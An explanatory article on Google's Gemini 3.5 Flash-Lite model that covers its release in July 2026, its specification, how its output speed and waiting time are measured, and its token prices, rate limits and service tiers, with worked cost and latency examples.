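# Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: speed, price and intended uses

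## What Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is a language model that Google released on 21 July 2026. It writes text in response to text, images, audio or video. It belongs to Flash-Lite, the lowest-priced tier of Google's Gemini models. Its main customers are software developers whose programs send a model large numbers of fairly simple requests, such as sorting messages, extracting figures from documents or translating short texts. Google advertises it as the fastest and most cost-effective model of the 3.5 generation.

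### Tokens and paid access

Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. According to a copy of Google's documentation on the site of the software company Apidog, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. Images, sound and video also enter the model as tokens, and Google bills by the token.

Developers use the model, which runs on Google's computers, by sending it requests from their own programs through an application programming interface (API). In the sample code in Google's developer guide, *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite*, a request contains the input, the model's name and a secret key that identifies the paying account. The answer comes back as text. Because the model's name takes up only one line of the request, developers can often switch to a cheaper or faster Gemini model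 with little work.

Google charges a higher rate for output tokens than for input tokens. A model can process all the tokens of an input together, but it writes its output one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model. Separate rates let the price reflect this difference, so writing a story from a one-line theme costs more than sorting a long complaint into one of five categories, if both requests have the same total number of tokens.

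Before answering, a model such as 3.5 Flash-Lite can write out intermediate reasoning in thinking tokens, which don't appear in the answer. These tend to improve results on hard problems, but they take time to write. Google also bills them as output, a rule that TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* records for one of the newer Gemini models. A one-word answer can therefore cost as much as a page of text if a page of thinking comes before it.

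Developers control how much Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasons by setting its thinking level to minimal, low, medium or high. The default is minimal. Google Cloud's specification for business customers, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, recommends minimal for classification, routing requests and extracting data into a structured format. It recommends medium or high when the model serves as a subagent, which does part of a job for another model, for example by writing code or running commands. Google Cloud warns that at the minimal level the model may stop using its tools too early on multi-step tasks.

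The reasoning setting complicates every comparison of speed, cost or quality. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the larger model that Google released on the same day, defaults to medium, so a developer who tries both models at their default settings is comparing different amounts of reasoning as well as different models. Flash-Lite may be fast and cheap at the minimal level and score well at the high level, but no single request will combine that speed and price with that score.

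### The Flash-Lite tier

Google has divided its recent Gemini generations into Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. In its list of API models, Google describes 2.5 Pro as suited to complex tasks, 2.5 Flash to high-volume tasks that require reasoning, and 2.5 Flash-Lite as the fastest and most budget-friendly of the family. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* similarly recommends Flash-Lite for cheap, high-volume work that does not need the reasoning depth of Flash.

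Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went on general release on 22 July 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite*. The first Flash-Lite model of the Gemini 3 series was 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google's API release notes list its preview on 3 March 2026 and its general release on 7 May. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed less than eleven weeks later and went straight to general release.

The Flash-Lite tier has since moved up. Google Cloud describes 3.5 Flash-Lite as a suitable replacement for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from the tier above that has the same prices per token. It also recommends 3.5 Flash-Lite for the less complex work that customers now give to Gemini 3 Flash.

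### The release of 21 July 2026

Google announced three models that day in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*. Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded 3.5 Flash in the middle tier. It has a lower output price and uses fewer output tokens for the same work. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is specialised for finding and repairing security flaws in software, and Google reserved it for governments and trusted partners.

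Google did not include Gemini 3.5 Pro, the generation's flagship, in the release. It said that partners were testing the model and that it would make it generally available as soon as it was ready. Google had promised the model for June, according to The Next Web's *Google shipped three cheap Gemini models and a Mythos rival*, and had reportedly held it back after disappointing coding results. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* cited a Bloomberg report that the model was months behind schedule. In September, the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu reported in *谷歌发布Gemini 3.8 Flash，强化Agent与编程能力，三周内第三次迭代* (2026) that Google had cancelled 3.5 Pro because its abilities had improved too little. Google's model lists from October and November do not include it.

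Demand for cheaper models was growing at the time. Much of it came from agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. Each step is another request, so a single task can use many tokens. Axios described a surge in the use of open models, which anyone can download and run, sometimes at lower cost, and judged that competition had shifted from benchmark scores towards price. It saw Flash-Lite as Google's offer to firms whose agents carry out millions of simple tasks. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) also described the launch as coming amid a series of releases that included open-source Chinese models.

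Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made the case for small models in May. "Companies are already blowing through their annual token budgets," The Next Web quoted him as saying. He added that a mix of Flash models could save firms more than $1 billion a year. Google sells those models, but the journalists and analysts who covered the July launch described the same pressure on costs.

### Specification

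The main technical details come from Google Cloud's specification. The knowledge cutoff comes from the model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's origins, test results and known limitations.

| Property | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|
| Name in API requests | gemini-3.5-flash-lite |
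| Input | Text, images, audio, video |
| Output | Text |
| Context window | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Maximum output | 65,536 tokens |
| Knowledge cutoff | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains |
| Default thinking level | Minimal |
| Release date | 21 July 2026 |
| Retirement date | 21 July 2027 or later |

The context window is the most material the model can process at once. A window of this size, usually rounded to "1M", holds nearly 800,000 English words. A single request may also contain up to 3,000 images, about 45 minutes of video with sound or about 8.4 hours of audio. The output limit, usually rounded to "64K", is about 49,000 words. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the same limits.

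Google DeepMind gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has learned nothing from its training data, as March 2026. In some domains, however, its knowledge may end in January 2025, as it does in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Google DeepMind does not list these domains, so a developer who needs recent facts should supply them in the request or connect the model to a search tool. The two dates would fit an older base model that Google later trained on newer material, but the model card does not say this.

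Some existing programs need changes before they can use the model. With earlier Gemini models, developers often lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, to make answers more repeatable. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignores custom temperature values, and Google advises developers to write explicit rules into their instructions instead. Requests that supply the opening words of the model's reply, once a common way to control the format of an answer, now return an error.

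Developers can use the model in the Gemini API through Google AI Studio and Android Studio, businesses through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and the public in the Gemini app. At launch, Google was also adding it to Google Search, so many people may see its output without having chosen a model.

### Descent and undisclosed details

Google DeepMind states in the model card that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite "is based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite", although the number 3.5 suggests a scaled-down version of Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the architecture, training data, hardware and software, the card refers readers to the older model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026). That older card names Gemini 3 Pro as the basis for 3.1 Flash-Lite and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture and training data. It also states that Google trained 3.1 Flash-Lite on its own Tensor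 Processing Units, which are chips designed for AI work.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is derived directly from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is also the obvious model to compare it with. Their model cards use almost the same words to describe their purpose, which is high-volume tasks where delay matters, like translation and classification. The newer card adds support for agentic workflows, the multi-step jobs that agents perform.

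Neither card explains what "based on" involves. Google may have trained the parent further, trained a new model to imitate it, or done something else. Google DeepMind has not published the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model acquires in training), which is the usual measure of a model's size, so "small" is an inference from the price, speed and name. The cards also do not describe the hardware that runs the model for customers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its speed comes from its size and how much from the hardware.

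### Place in Google's range in December 2026

Google has released many models since July, including Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, 3.8 Flash in September and the Gemini 4 generation in the autumn. Gemini 4 models are named after chemical elements instead of the old tiers. At the end of November, Google Cloud's *Google models* listed Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon for the most demanding work, along with Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon, which Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google had introduced that month. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes one for complex coding and analysis.

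Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite remains the newest general-purpose model of its tier. The only later model with the Flash-Lite name, Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS of 22 September, only turns text into speech. Of the other later models, Hydrogen is the closest in purpose, but Rojas (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*, calls it the workhorse of the range, the word Google uses for its Flash models. Google's developer guide now describes 3.5 Flash-Lite as a previous-generation release that is still available for production use. In September, when Google restricted the 2.5 models to existing users, it directed new projects to 3.5 Flash-Lite or 3.8 Flash.

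### What Google claims

In its release post, Google calls 3.5 Flash-Lite "the fastest model in the 3.5 series" and its "most cost-effective 3.5-class model". The developer guide describes it as "fastest, lowest-cost". Lowest cost is a different claim from cost-effectiveness, which depends on quality as well as price.

Both claims apply only to the 3.5 generation. With 3.5 Pro unreleased and 3.5 Flash Cyber closed to ordinary customers, the only other general-purpose model in that generation was 3.5 Flash, a more capable and more expensive product that Google had released in May. Even that comparison now has little practical value, because Google has redirected API requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash since 8 October.

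The claims don't cover Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although it is still on sale, costs less per token and has about the same published output speed. Google made nearly the same claim about that model in March. Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model for high-volume developer workloads* quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who called it "our fastest, most cost-effective Gemini 3 model yet". Google Cloud's model list still describes it as "our most cost-efficient model", without limiting the claim to one generation.

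Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite generates 350 output tokens per second, a figure it credits to Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. The figure is a measurement rather than a maximum, so press reports of "up to 350" are imprecise. Individual requests can run faster or slower, and Google DeepMind's list of known limitations includes "occasional slowness or timeout issues".

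## Output speed and waiting time

Google's figure of 350 tokens per second is Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's output speed once it starts writing. It excludes the wait before the first word appears, which can be longer than the writing time. The figure is also of little use for estimating how long a job of a million documents will take, because a company can run many requests at once.

### Measures of speed

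Output speed is the number of tokens per second a model generates for one request after it starts writing. At 350 tokens per second, a model produces about 260 English words per second, far faster than anyone can read. This speed mainly benefits software that needs the complete answer before its next step.

Time to first token is the number of seconds between sending a request and receiving the first token of any kind. It includes network travel, any queue at the provider's end and the time the model takes to process the prompt. Time to first answer token runs until the first token of the visible answer, so it also includes any thinking. The two times are the same if the model does not think, or if the provider withholds the thinking tokens, because the first token the customer receives is then part of the answer.

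System throughput is the total number of tokens that a service generates per second across all the requests it is running. A service that handles 100 requests simultaneously, each at 200 tokens per second, has an output speed of 200 tokens per second and a system throughput of 20,000. *System & Hardware Benchmarking Methodology* describes how Artificial Analysis measures throughput on hardware. The company keeps a fixed number of queries running for three minutes, replacing each one as soon as it finishes. It then raises the number from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on until total output stops growing. Outsiders cannot do the same for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, because Google controls the machines that run it and shares them among its customers.

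Much of the industry uses "throughput" more loosely. Some providers use it to mean the output speed of a single request, while Google recommends Flash-Lite for "high throughput" work, meaning large volumes of requests.

### How a model produces text

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. It stores intermediate results for each token in memory, in the key-value cache, so that it does not have to compute them again.

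In the second stage, decoding, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must choose them in order. In the simplest case, an answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 passes through the model. At 350 tokens per second, each token takes about 2.9 milliseconds.

A long prompt mainly delays the start of the answer, while the time spent writing depends mainly on the answer's length. How much a long prompt adds to the wait depends on the model's design. In the standard design, each token of the prompt draws on all the tokens before it, so the computation for this step roughly quadruples when the prompt doubles in length. Epoch AI, a research group, measured time to first token at different prompt lengths for two GPT and two Claude models with reasoning switched off.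 The wait grew almost in proportion to prompt length for the Claude models and more steeply for the GPT models. The comparison did not include a Gemini model, so it does not show how the wait for Flash-Lite grows as a prompt approaches the limit of a million tokens.

### What determines output speed

During decoding, the chips usually spend more time fetching the model's parameters from memory than calculating with them. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that a chip can fetch per second, therefore sets a ceiling for a single request:

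output speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ data fetched per token

A hypothetical model that needs 10 billion parameters for each token, at one byte per parameter, must fetch 10 gigabytes at each step. On chips with a combined bandwidth of 5,000 gigabytes per second, this takes 2 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 500 tokens per second if each pass yields one token. Halving the number of parameters needed per token would double this limit. A long prompt lowers the limit because the chips must also fetch the key-value cache at each step.

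Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture of experts. Such a model contains many groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. According to the card, this makes it possible to "decouple total model capacity from computation and serving cost per token". The speed of a single request depends more on the active parameters, those the model uses for a given token, than on the total.

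Batching raises system throughput but often lowers the output speed of each request. The chips fetch a set of parameters once and apply it to the next token of many requests. Suppose a machine generates 400 tokens per second for a single request, and 250 for each of 64 requests in a batch. Each answer is slower in the batch, but the machine generates 16,000 tokens per second in total, 40 times as many. A provider can therefore offer the same model as a faster, more expensive service or a slower, cheaper one. Batching raises throughput less in a mixture-of-experts model, because different requests need different experts and the chips must fetch more of the model.

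Speculative decoding gets more than one token out of each pass. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in parallel, much as it reads a prompt. It keeps the draft up to the first token that it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the draft is *k* tokens long, one pass yields on average

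(1 − *p*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *p*) tokens.

With drafts of four tokens, this comes to about 3.4 tokens per pass if *p* is 0.8 and 1.9 if *p* is 0.5. Predictable text, such as standard phrases or data in a fixed format, therefore comes out faster than unusual text, and a single model's output speed can vary quite a lot between kinds of work.

Google has confirmed little of this for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro is a sparse mixture of experts, and the chain of model cards linking it to Flash-Lite implies that Flash-Lite is one too. None of the cards gives the number of active parameters, so a low number is only an inference. The cards cite the large, fast memory of Google's Tensor Processing Units as an advantage, but only for training. They do not mention speculative decoding or the batch sizes that Google uses to serve customers. Google may well use both speculative decoding and batching,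 since they are common ways to cut the cost of serving a model.

### How Artificial Analysis measures speed

The figure of 350 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), which reports tests the company ran before the release, with Flash-Lite set to high reasoning. Artificial Analysis has since changed its method, so its recent figures are not comparable with the one Google advertises.

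Until November 2026, the headline figure was output speed as defined above, which excludes the initial wait. Artificial Analysis sent prompts of about 10,000 input tokens every three hours and published the median over the previous 72 hours. It counted tokens for every company's models with an OpenAI tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens.

Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes the method that replaced this one on 3 November. The company now tests current models every six hours on four kinds of work: single requests of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 input tokens, and multi-turn agent tasks. It draws the prompts from a large, varied set, partly because speculative decoding makes speed depend on the type of text, and sends the same prompts to every service in a run. For each kind of work, it takes the median result of each run and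 averages these medians over five days. The headline figure is the equally weighted average of the four results.

Artificial Analysis also now measures speed by dividing all output tokens, including thinking tokens, by the time from sending the request to receiving the final token. This end-to-end speed includes the wait before output begins, so it is lower than output speed for the same request. The company now uses each provider's own token counts, and it records a speed of zero for requests that fail on the provider's side.

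The tests run from us-central1, a Google Cloud data centre region. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that this location may favour some providers, because the waiting times include network delay. Google may be one of them. Developers in Asia or Europe may wait longer than the published times, although distance has little effect on output speed.

Artificial Analysis prohibits providers from singling out its requests to run them on reserved machines or in smaller batches than ordinary customers' requests. It checks this with separate anonymous accounts. These checks are less informative before a release, when there is no ordinary traffic to compare.

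### Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Google's other models

The table shows the output speeds, in tokens per second, that Artificial Analysis measured for six Google models. The March figures come from the table Google DeepMind published with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Figures in different columns are not comparable.

| Model | Output speed (old method) | End-to-end speed (since 3 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 366 (March) | – |
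| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 363 (March), 363 (October) | 317 (20 November) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 350 (July, before release) | 327 (29 November) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 304 (July, before release) | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Over 280 (May, before release), 219 (September) | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 249 (March) | – |

Google's claim holds within the 3.5 generation. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports over 280 tokens per second for the larger model, so Flash-Lite was up to 25% faster in pre-release tests. It was also 15% faster than Gemini 3.6 Flash.

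Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has roughly the same output speed as its two Flash-Lite predecessors. It was about 4% slower than both under the old measurement method. Under the new method, Artificial Analysis measured 327 tokens per second for 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3% faster than the 317 it had measured for 3.1 Flash-Lite nine days earlier. These differences are too small to rank the models, since readings for a single model can vary by more. Similar speeds would also be expected if the newer model kept its parent's architecture, although Google has not said that the two have the same number of active parameters.

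The figure of 366 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite may come from a different version than the one most customers used. Google's notes on its evaluation methods link to the Artificial Analysis page for a September 2025 preview, which came out two months after the general release.

The change in measurement method probably accounts for most of the apparent drop in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's speed between March and November. Artificial Analysis still measured 363 tokens per second on 26 October, eight days before the new method took effect. The later figure for 3.5 Flash-Lite, 327 tokens per second, includes waiting time, so the model must have generated text faster than that. The figure therefore doesn't show that Google slowed the model down after launch.

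Figures from live traffic are more favourable to the new model. The software company Vercel publishes the median speeds it observes on its gateway, which passes developers' requests to many providers. On 22 November, Vercel's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite* listed 409 tokens per second on one of Google's two services and 353 on the other. A model with the price and release date of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ran at 254, which would make the newer model at least 39% faster. However, customers may send the two models different work at different thinking levels, whereas Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts. The live figures show that ordinary customers get speeds around the advertised 350, but they are weak evidence that the new model is faster than 3.1 Flash-Lite.

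### Waiting time and thinking levels

On 29 November, Artificial Analysis put the time to first answer token for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 4.38 seconds. The median for models in a similar price range was 9.11 seconds.

At 350 tokens per second, the model writes a 500-token answer (about 375 words) in 1.4 seconds. With a wait of 4.38 seconds before the first word appears, the whole request takes about 5.8 seconds, three quarters of which is the wait. Using the November speed of 327 tokens per second would give 1.5 seconds of writing and a total of 5.9 seconds, but would count part of the wait twice, since that speed already includes it.

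Artificial Analysis does not state which thinking level produced the 4.38 seconds. It was probably high, because the company labelled its launch tests of the model "high reasoning" and responses at the minimal level normally start much sooner. Vercel recorded a median time to first token of 0.5 to 0.6 seconds on live traffic, where many developers presumably keep the default thinking level. Thinking may not explain the whole difference, because the Artificial Analysis average also includes 100,000-token prompts, which take longer to process at any level.

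In a table that covers 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash, Google says the minimal setting matches "no thinking" for most queries, though the model may still reason briefly about complex tasks. The low setting is also meant to keep delay and cost down, and medium is meant as a balance for most tasks.

Batra (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini Omni*, timed Gemini 3.5 Flash at each of its four settings on a simple puzzle with a one-token answer. Flash-Lite is a smaller model with the same four settings.

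| Thinking level | Thinking tokens | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0 | 0.93 seconds |
| Low | 245 | 1.97 seconds |
| Medium | 302 | 2.21 seconds |
| High | 387 | 2.42 seconds |

The answer was 5 at every thinking level, so the extra thinking did not improve the answer on this puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also took 0.93 seconds. These are single runs, but they fit the account of decoding above. The high level added 387 tokens and 1.49 seconds, or about 260 tokens per second, which is close to the output speed that Artificial Analysis measured for 3.5 Flash. The model evidently writes its thinking at about the same speed as its answer.

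The total time of a request is therefore roughly

*T* = *w* + (*h* + *a*) ÷ *s*

where *w* is the time to first token without thinking, *h* the number of thinking tokens, *a* the number of answer tokens and *s* the output speed. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, reasonable values are half a second for *w* and 350 for *s*. An answer of 500 tokens then takes 1.9 seconds with no thinking and 3.0 seconds with the 387 thinking tokens of Batra's puzzle. A wait of 4.38 seconds would correspond to about 1,350 thinking tokens, if thinking alone caused the delay. Harder problems need more, and the wait grows with them.

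Output speed hardly matters for the simplest work. A model that sorts a message into a category at the minimal thinking level may write only five tokens, which takes 0.014 seconds at 350 tokens per second. Doubling the output speed would save 0.007 seconds from a total wait of about half a second. A shorter prompt or a closer data centre would save more. Output speed starts to matter when the model writes long answers or thinks at length.

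Google also states that 3.5 Flash-Lite completes high-volume tasks with less delay than 3.5 Flash, and the available readings support this. On 15 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* put 3.5 Flash's time to first answer token at 20.21 seconds, almost 16 seconds longer than Flash-Lite's. Artificial Analysis was still using its old method then, which estimated this wait from the average number of thinking tokens, but the change of method is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

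The comparison with older Flash-Lite models is less clear. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists a wait of 11.16 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning on 4 December. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Artificial Analysis measured 8.12 seconds on 20 November, nearly twice the wait for 3.5 Flash-Lite. Eleven days earlier, however, its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* listed only 3.20 seconds, somewhat less than for 3.5 Flash-Lite. The company had already switched to the new method by the earlier date.

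### Variation and slowdowns

Part of that swing may come from how often Artificial Analysis tests older models. It tests them every 18 hours instead of every six, so a five-day average includes six or seven runs instead of 20, and one or two slow runs can shift it considerably.

Responses are sometimes slow. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is very slow and inconsistent*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reported six small classification requests to the model's preview version. Each had 300 to 400 input tokens and about 50 output tokens, with thinking set to minimal and no thinking tokens used. Four requests took between 0.60 and 0.68 seconds, while the other two took 15.25 and 20.27 seconds with the same prompts. The median was 0.66 seconds and the mean was 6.3 seconds, so a provider could truthfully publish a median that hides delays in a third of the requests.

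Six requests are too few to show how often such delays happen, and the post concerns an older model in preview. But Google DeepMind also warns of occasional slowness and timeouts in 3.5 Flash-Lite. A developer whose users are waiting for a reply should look at the slowest few per cent of requests as well as the median, and have the program retry after a set time limit.

Output speed also changes over longer periods. Measured by the old method, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from over 280 tokens per second before its release in May to 219 in September. Few customers use the machines before a release, and Google may later have given the model larger batches or fewer chips. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the same output speed in October as in March. For 3.5 Flash-Lite, Vercel has at another time shown a median of 270 tokens per second, well below its two readings of 22 November. The advertised 350 fairly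 describes typical performance, but it is not guaranteed.

### Large jobs and rate limits

For a large job, the number of requests that run in parallel matters more than the speed of each one. Suppose a company wants to extract a few facts from a million documents, each with 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens. At the minimal level, the model takes about 0.5 seconds to start responding to each request and 0.29 seconds to write the response. A million requests sent one after another take nine days, and would still take more than seven days if the output speed doubled. With 100 requests running at all times, the job finishes in 2.2 hours at the present speed.

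Google's *Rate limits* lists caps on requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day. The caps apply to a whole project, so creating more API keys does not raise them. A request that exceeds any cap returns an error. The caps depend on the model and on the customer's usage tier, which rises with past spending. Customers can look up their own caps in Google AI Studio. Google does not guarantee the stated capacity.

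Some accounts, depending on their billing history, also have a cap on spending in any ten-minute period. At Flash-Lite's standard prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, processing the million documents costs $550. The following table shows the shortest time each tier would need to finish the job if this cap were the only limit.

| Usage tier | Condition for entry | Spending cap per 10 minutes | Shortest time for the job |
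|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Active billing account | $10 | 9.2 hours |
| Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since first payment | $50 | 1.8 hours |
| Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since first payment | $200 | 28 minutes |

A Tier 1 customer could not finish the job without moving to a higher tier, because Tier 1 also has a billing cap of $250. At Tier 3, the company would have to send about 36,000 requests per minute and keep nearly 500 running at once. Its limits on requests and input tokens per minute might stop it well before that. A faster model would reduce the number of requests that have to run in parallel to reach these caps, but it would not raise the caps.

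Customers who do not need immediate answers can submit requests in large files through Google's Batch API, which processes them later. The main limit is the number of tokens a customer can have queued for each model. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this is 10 million at Tier 1, 500 million at Tier 2 and 1 billion at Tier 3. The million documents contain 1 billion input tokens, so a Tier 3 customer could queue them all at once, while a Tier 1 customer would have to submit them in 100 portions. Google also limits customers to 100 batch requests running at a time, input files of 2 gigabytes each and 20 gigabytes of total storage.

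Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the same queue limits. Gemini 3.6 Flash has lower limits at the first two tiers (3 million and 400 million tokens). The difference matters most to new customers. In *Guidance request*, another post on Google's forum, a developer planned to extract the text from 316,000 photographed pages with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has the same limits as 3.6 Flash. The developer already had to upload the images in waves because they came to about 46 gigabytes, and asked Google for a temporary increase because a new account could queue only 3 million tokens. If each page took 1,000 tokens, the job would need 106 batches of up to 3,000 pages. With Flash-Lite, it would need 32 batches of up to 10,000 pages.

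## Price per token

Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest prices in the 3.5 generation. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost five times as much for input ($1.50) and 3.6 times as much for output ($9.00). But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is cheaper for text, at $0.25 for input and $1.50 for output, and a few customers can still use an older Flash-Lite model that costs less than either.

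### The standard price

The cost of a request in dollars is

*C* = (0.30 × *i* + 2.50 × (*h* + *a*)) ÷ 1,000,000

where *i* is the number of input tokens, *h* the number of thinking tokens and *a* the number of answer tokens. A request with 1,000 input tokens and a 200-token answer costs $0.0008 without thinking. Output makes up a sixth of the tokens but five eighths of the cost, because an output token costs more than eight times as much as an input token.

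Thinking can easily double the cost of a request. The 387 thinking tokens used on Batra's puzzle would add $0.00097 to this request, more than the rest of it costs.

Flash-Lite's price per token is the same for prompts of any length. Some larger models cost more per token for long prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's input price, for example, doubles when a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. A prompt that fills Flash-Lite's whole context window, such as 45 minutes of video with sound, costs about 31 cents. Since 1 September, the model has been able to pick out the parts of a video it needs instead of reading all of it, which Google says saves up to 88% of the tokens for long videos.

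### Services and delay

Google sells the model through several services that differ in price and in how quickly they return answers. The prices below are per million tokens and come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The deferred service appears in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

| Service | Input | Cached input | Output | Delay |
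|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | $0.54 | $0.054 | $4.50 | Precedence over standard requests, up to a limit |
| Standard | $0.30 | $0.03 | $2.50 | Immediate processing, with no guaranteed speed |
| Flex | $0.15 | $0.015 | $1.25 | Lower cost in return for a possible wait |
| Batch | $0.15 | $0.015 | $1.25 | Results arrive later |
| Deferred | $0.15 | $0.015 | $1.25 | Target of 24 hours |

Standard suits most programs in which a person or another program is waiting for the reply. Priority costs 1.8 times as much and is meant for work where an occasional slow response does harm, such as a live customer service line. Each customer has a limit on priority traffic. Since 10 September, Google Cloud has moved requests above that limit to Standard only when it lacks the spare capacity to prioritize them. Google's price lists do not specify a waiting time or output speed for Priority, so it makes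 sense to measure the benefit before paying the higher price.

Batch suits large jobs that don't need immediate results, such as processing an archive overnight. Flex, which Google introduced with Priority in April 2026, gives the same discount.

The deferred service has been generally available on Google Cloud since 16 November. Google queues requests for off-peak hours and aims to complete them within 24 hours. The service suits background work by agents because Google keeps the state of each exchange for seven days, so a later request can continue from it. Deferred requests never fall back to the standard service, so the customer always gets the discount, but the completion time is not guaranteed.

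Google Cloud charges only for requests that succeed. Companies that need a fixed amount of capacity can also reserve it in advance.

### Repeated input

Many programs send the same material with every request, such as a product manual or a long set of instructions. With context caching, Google stores this input and charges $0.03 per million tokens when later requests reuse it, a tenth of the normal price. Storage costs a further $1.00 per million tokens per hour.

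Suppose a help service answers 100 questions an hour from a manual of 50,000 tokens. Sending the manual with every question costs $1.50 an hour. Caching it reduces this to $0.20, with $0.15 for reading the manual and $0.05 for storing it, not counting the initial processing.

Each reading of a cached prompt saves $0.27 per million tokens, so it takes four readings in an hour to cover the storage price, whatever the prompt's length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needs five because its input is cheaper. In batch processing, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite needs eight, because the saving per reading halves while Google still lists the full storage price. Customers also have little control over when a batch runs, which makes it harder to fit eight readings into an hour.

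### Location, searches and the free tier

Google Cloud charges 10% more for requests that do not go through its global endpoint, which lets Google process a request in any region. Customers who need processing to stay in the United States or the European Union therefore pay $0.33 and $2.75. Google introduced this surcharge for its Gemini 3 models on 1 July 2026.

Customers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. Google Cloud charges the normal price for a fine-tuned model at the global endpoint and 1.5 times that price elsewhere.

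Web searches can cost far more than tokens. When a developer connects the model to Google Search, the first 5,000 searches a month are free, but the customer's other recent Gemini models share that allowance. After that, Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches, or 1.4 cents each. One search therefore costs 17.5 times as much as a request with 1,000 input and 200 output tokens, and one request can trigger several searches. Google does not charge for the retrieved text as input.

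The free allowance was larger for the 2.5 models. Google Cloud gave customers of 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite 1,500 free requests with searches per day, then charged $35 per 1,000 requests, however many searches each one needed. Making 1,000 such requests a day used to be free. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it costs about $350 a month at one search per request. Beyond the free allowance, the new pricing is cheaper for requests that need one or two searches and more expensive for those that need three or more.

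Developers can also use Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for free, with lower rate limits. Google uses content from free requests, but not paid ones, to improve its products. Free use does not include context caching or, through the API, Google Search. It suits trials and small personal projects, but not work with customers' private documents.

### Comparison with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite

For text, images and video, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs 20% more per input token and 67% more per output token than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The increase in a customer's bill depends on the ratio of output to input tokens. The following table gives the combined cost of a million input tokens and their output.

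| Output tokens per 100 input tokens | Typical work | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash-Lite | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorting messages | $0.265 | $0.325 | 23% |
| 10 | Summarising | $0.40 | $0.55 | 38% |
| 20 | Extracting data | $0.55 | $0.80 | 45% |
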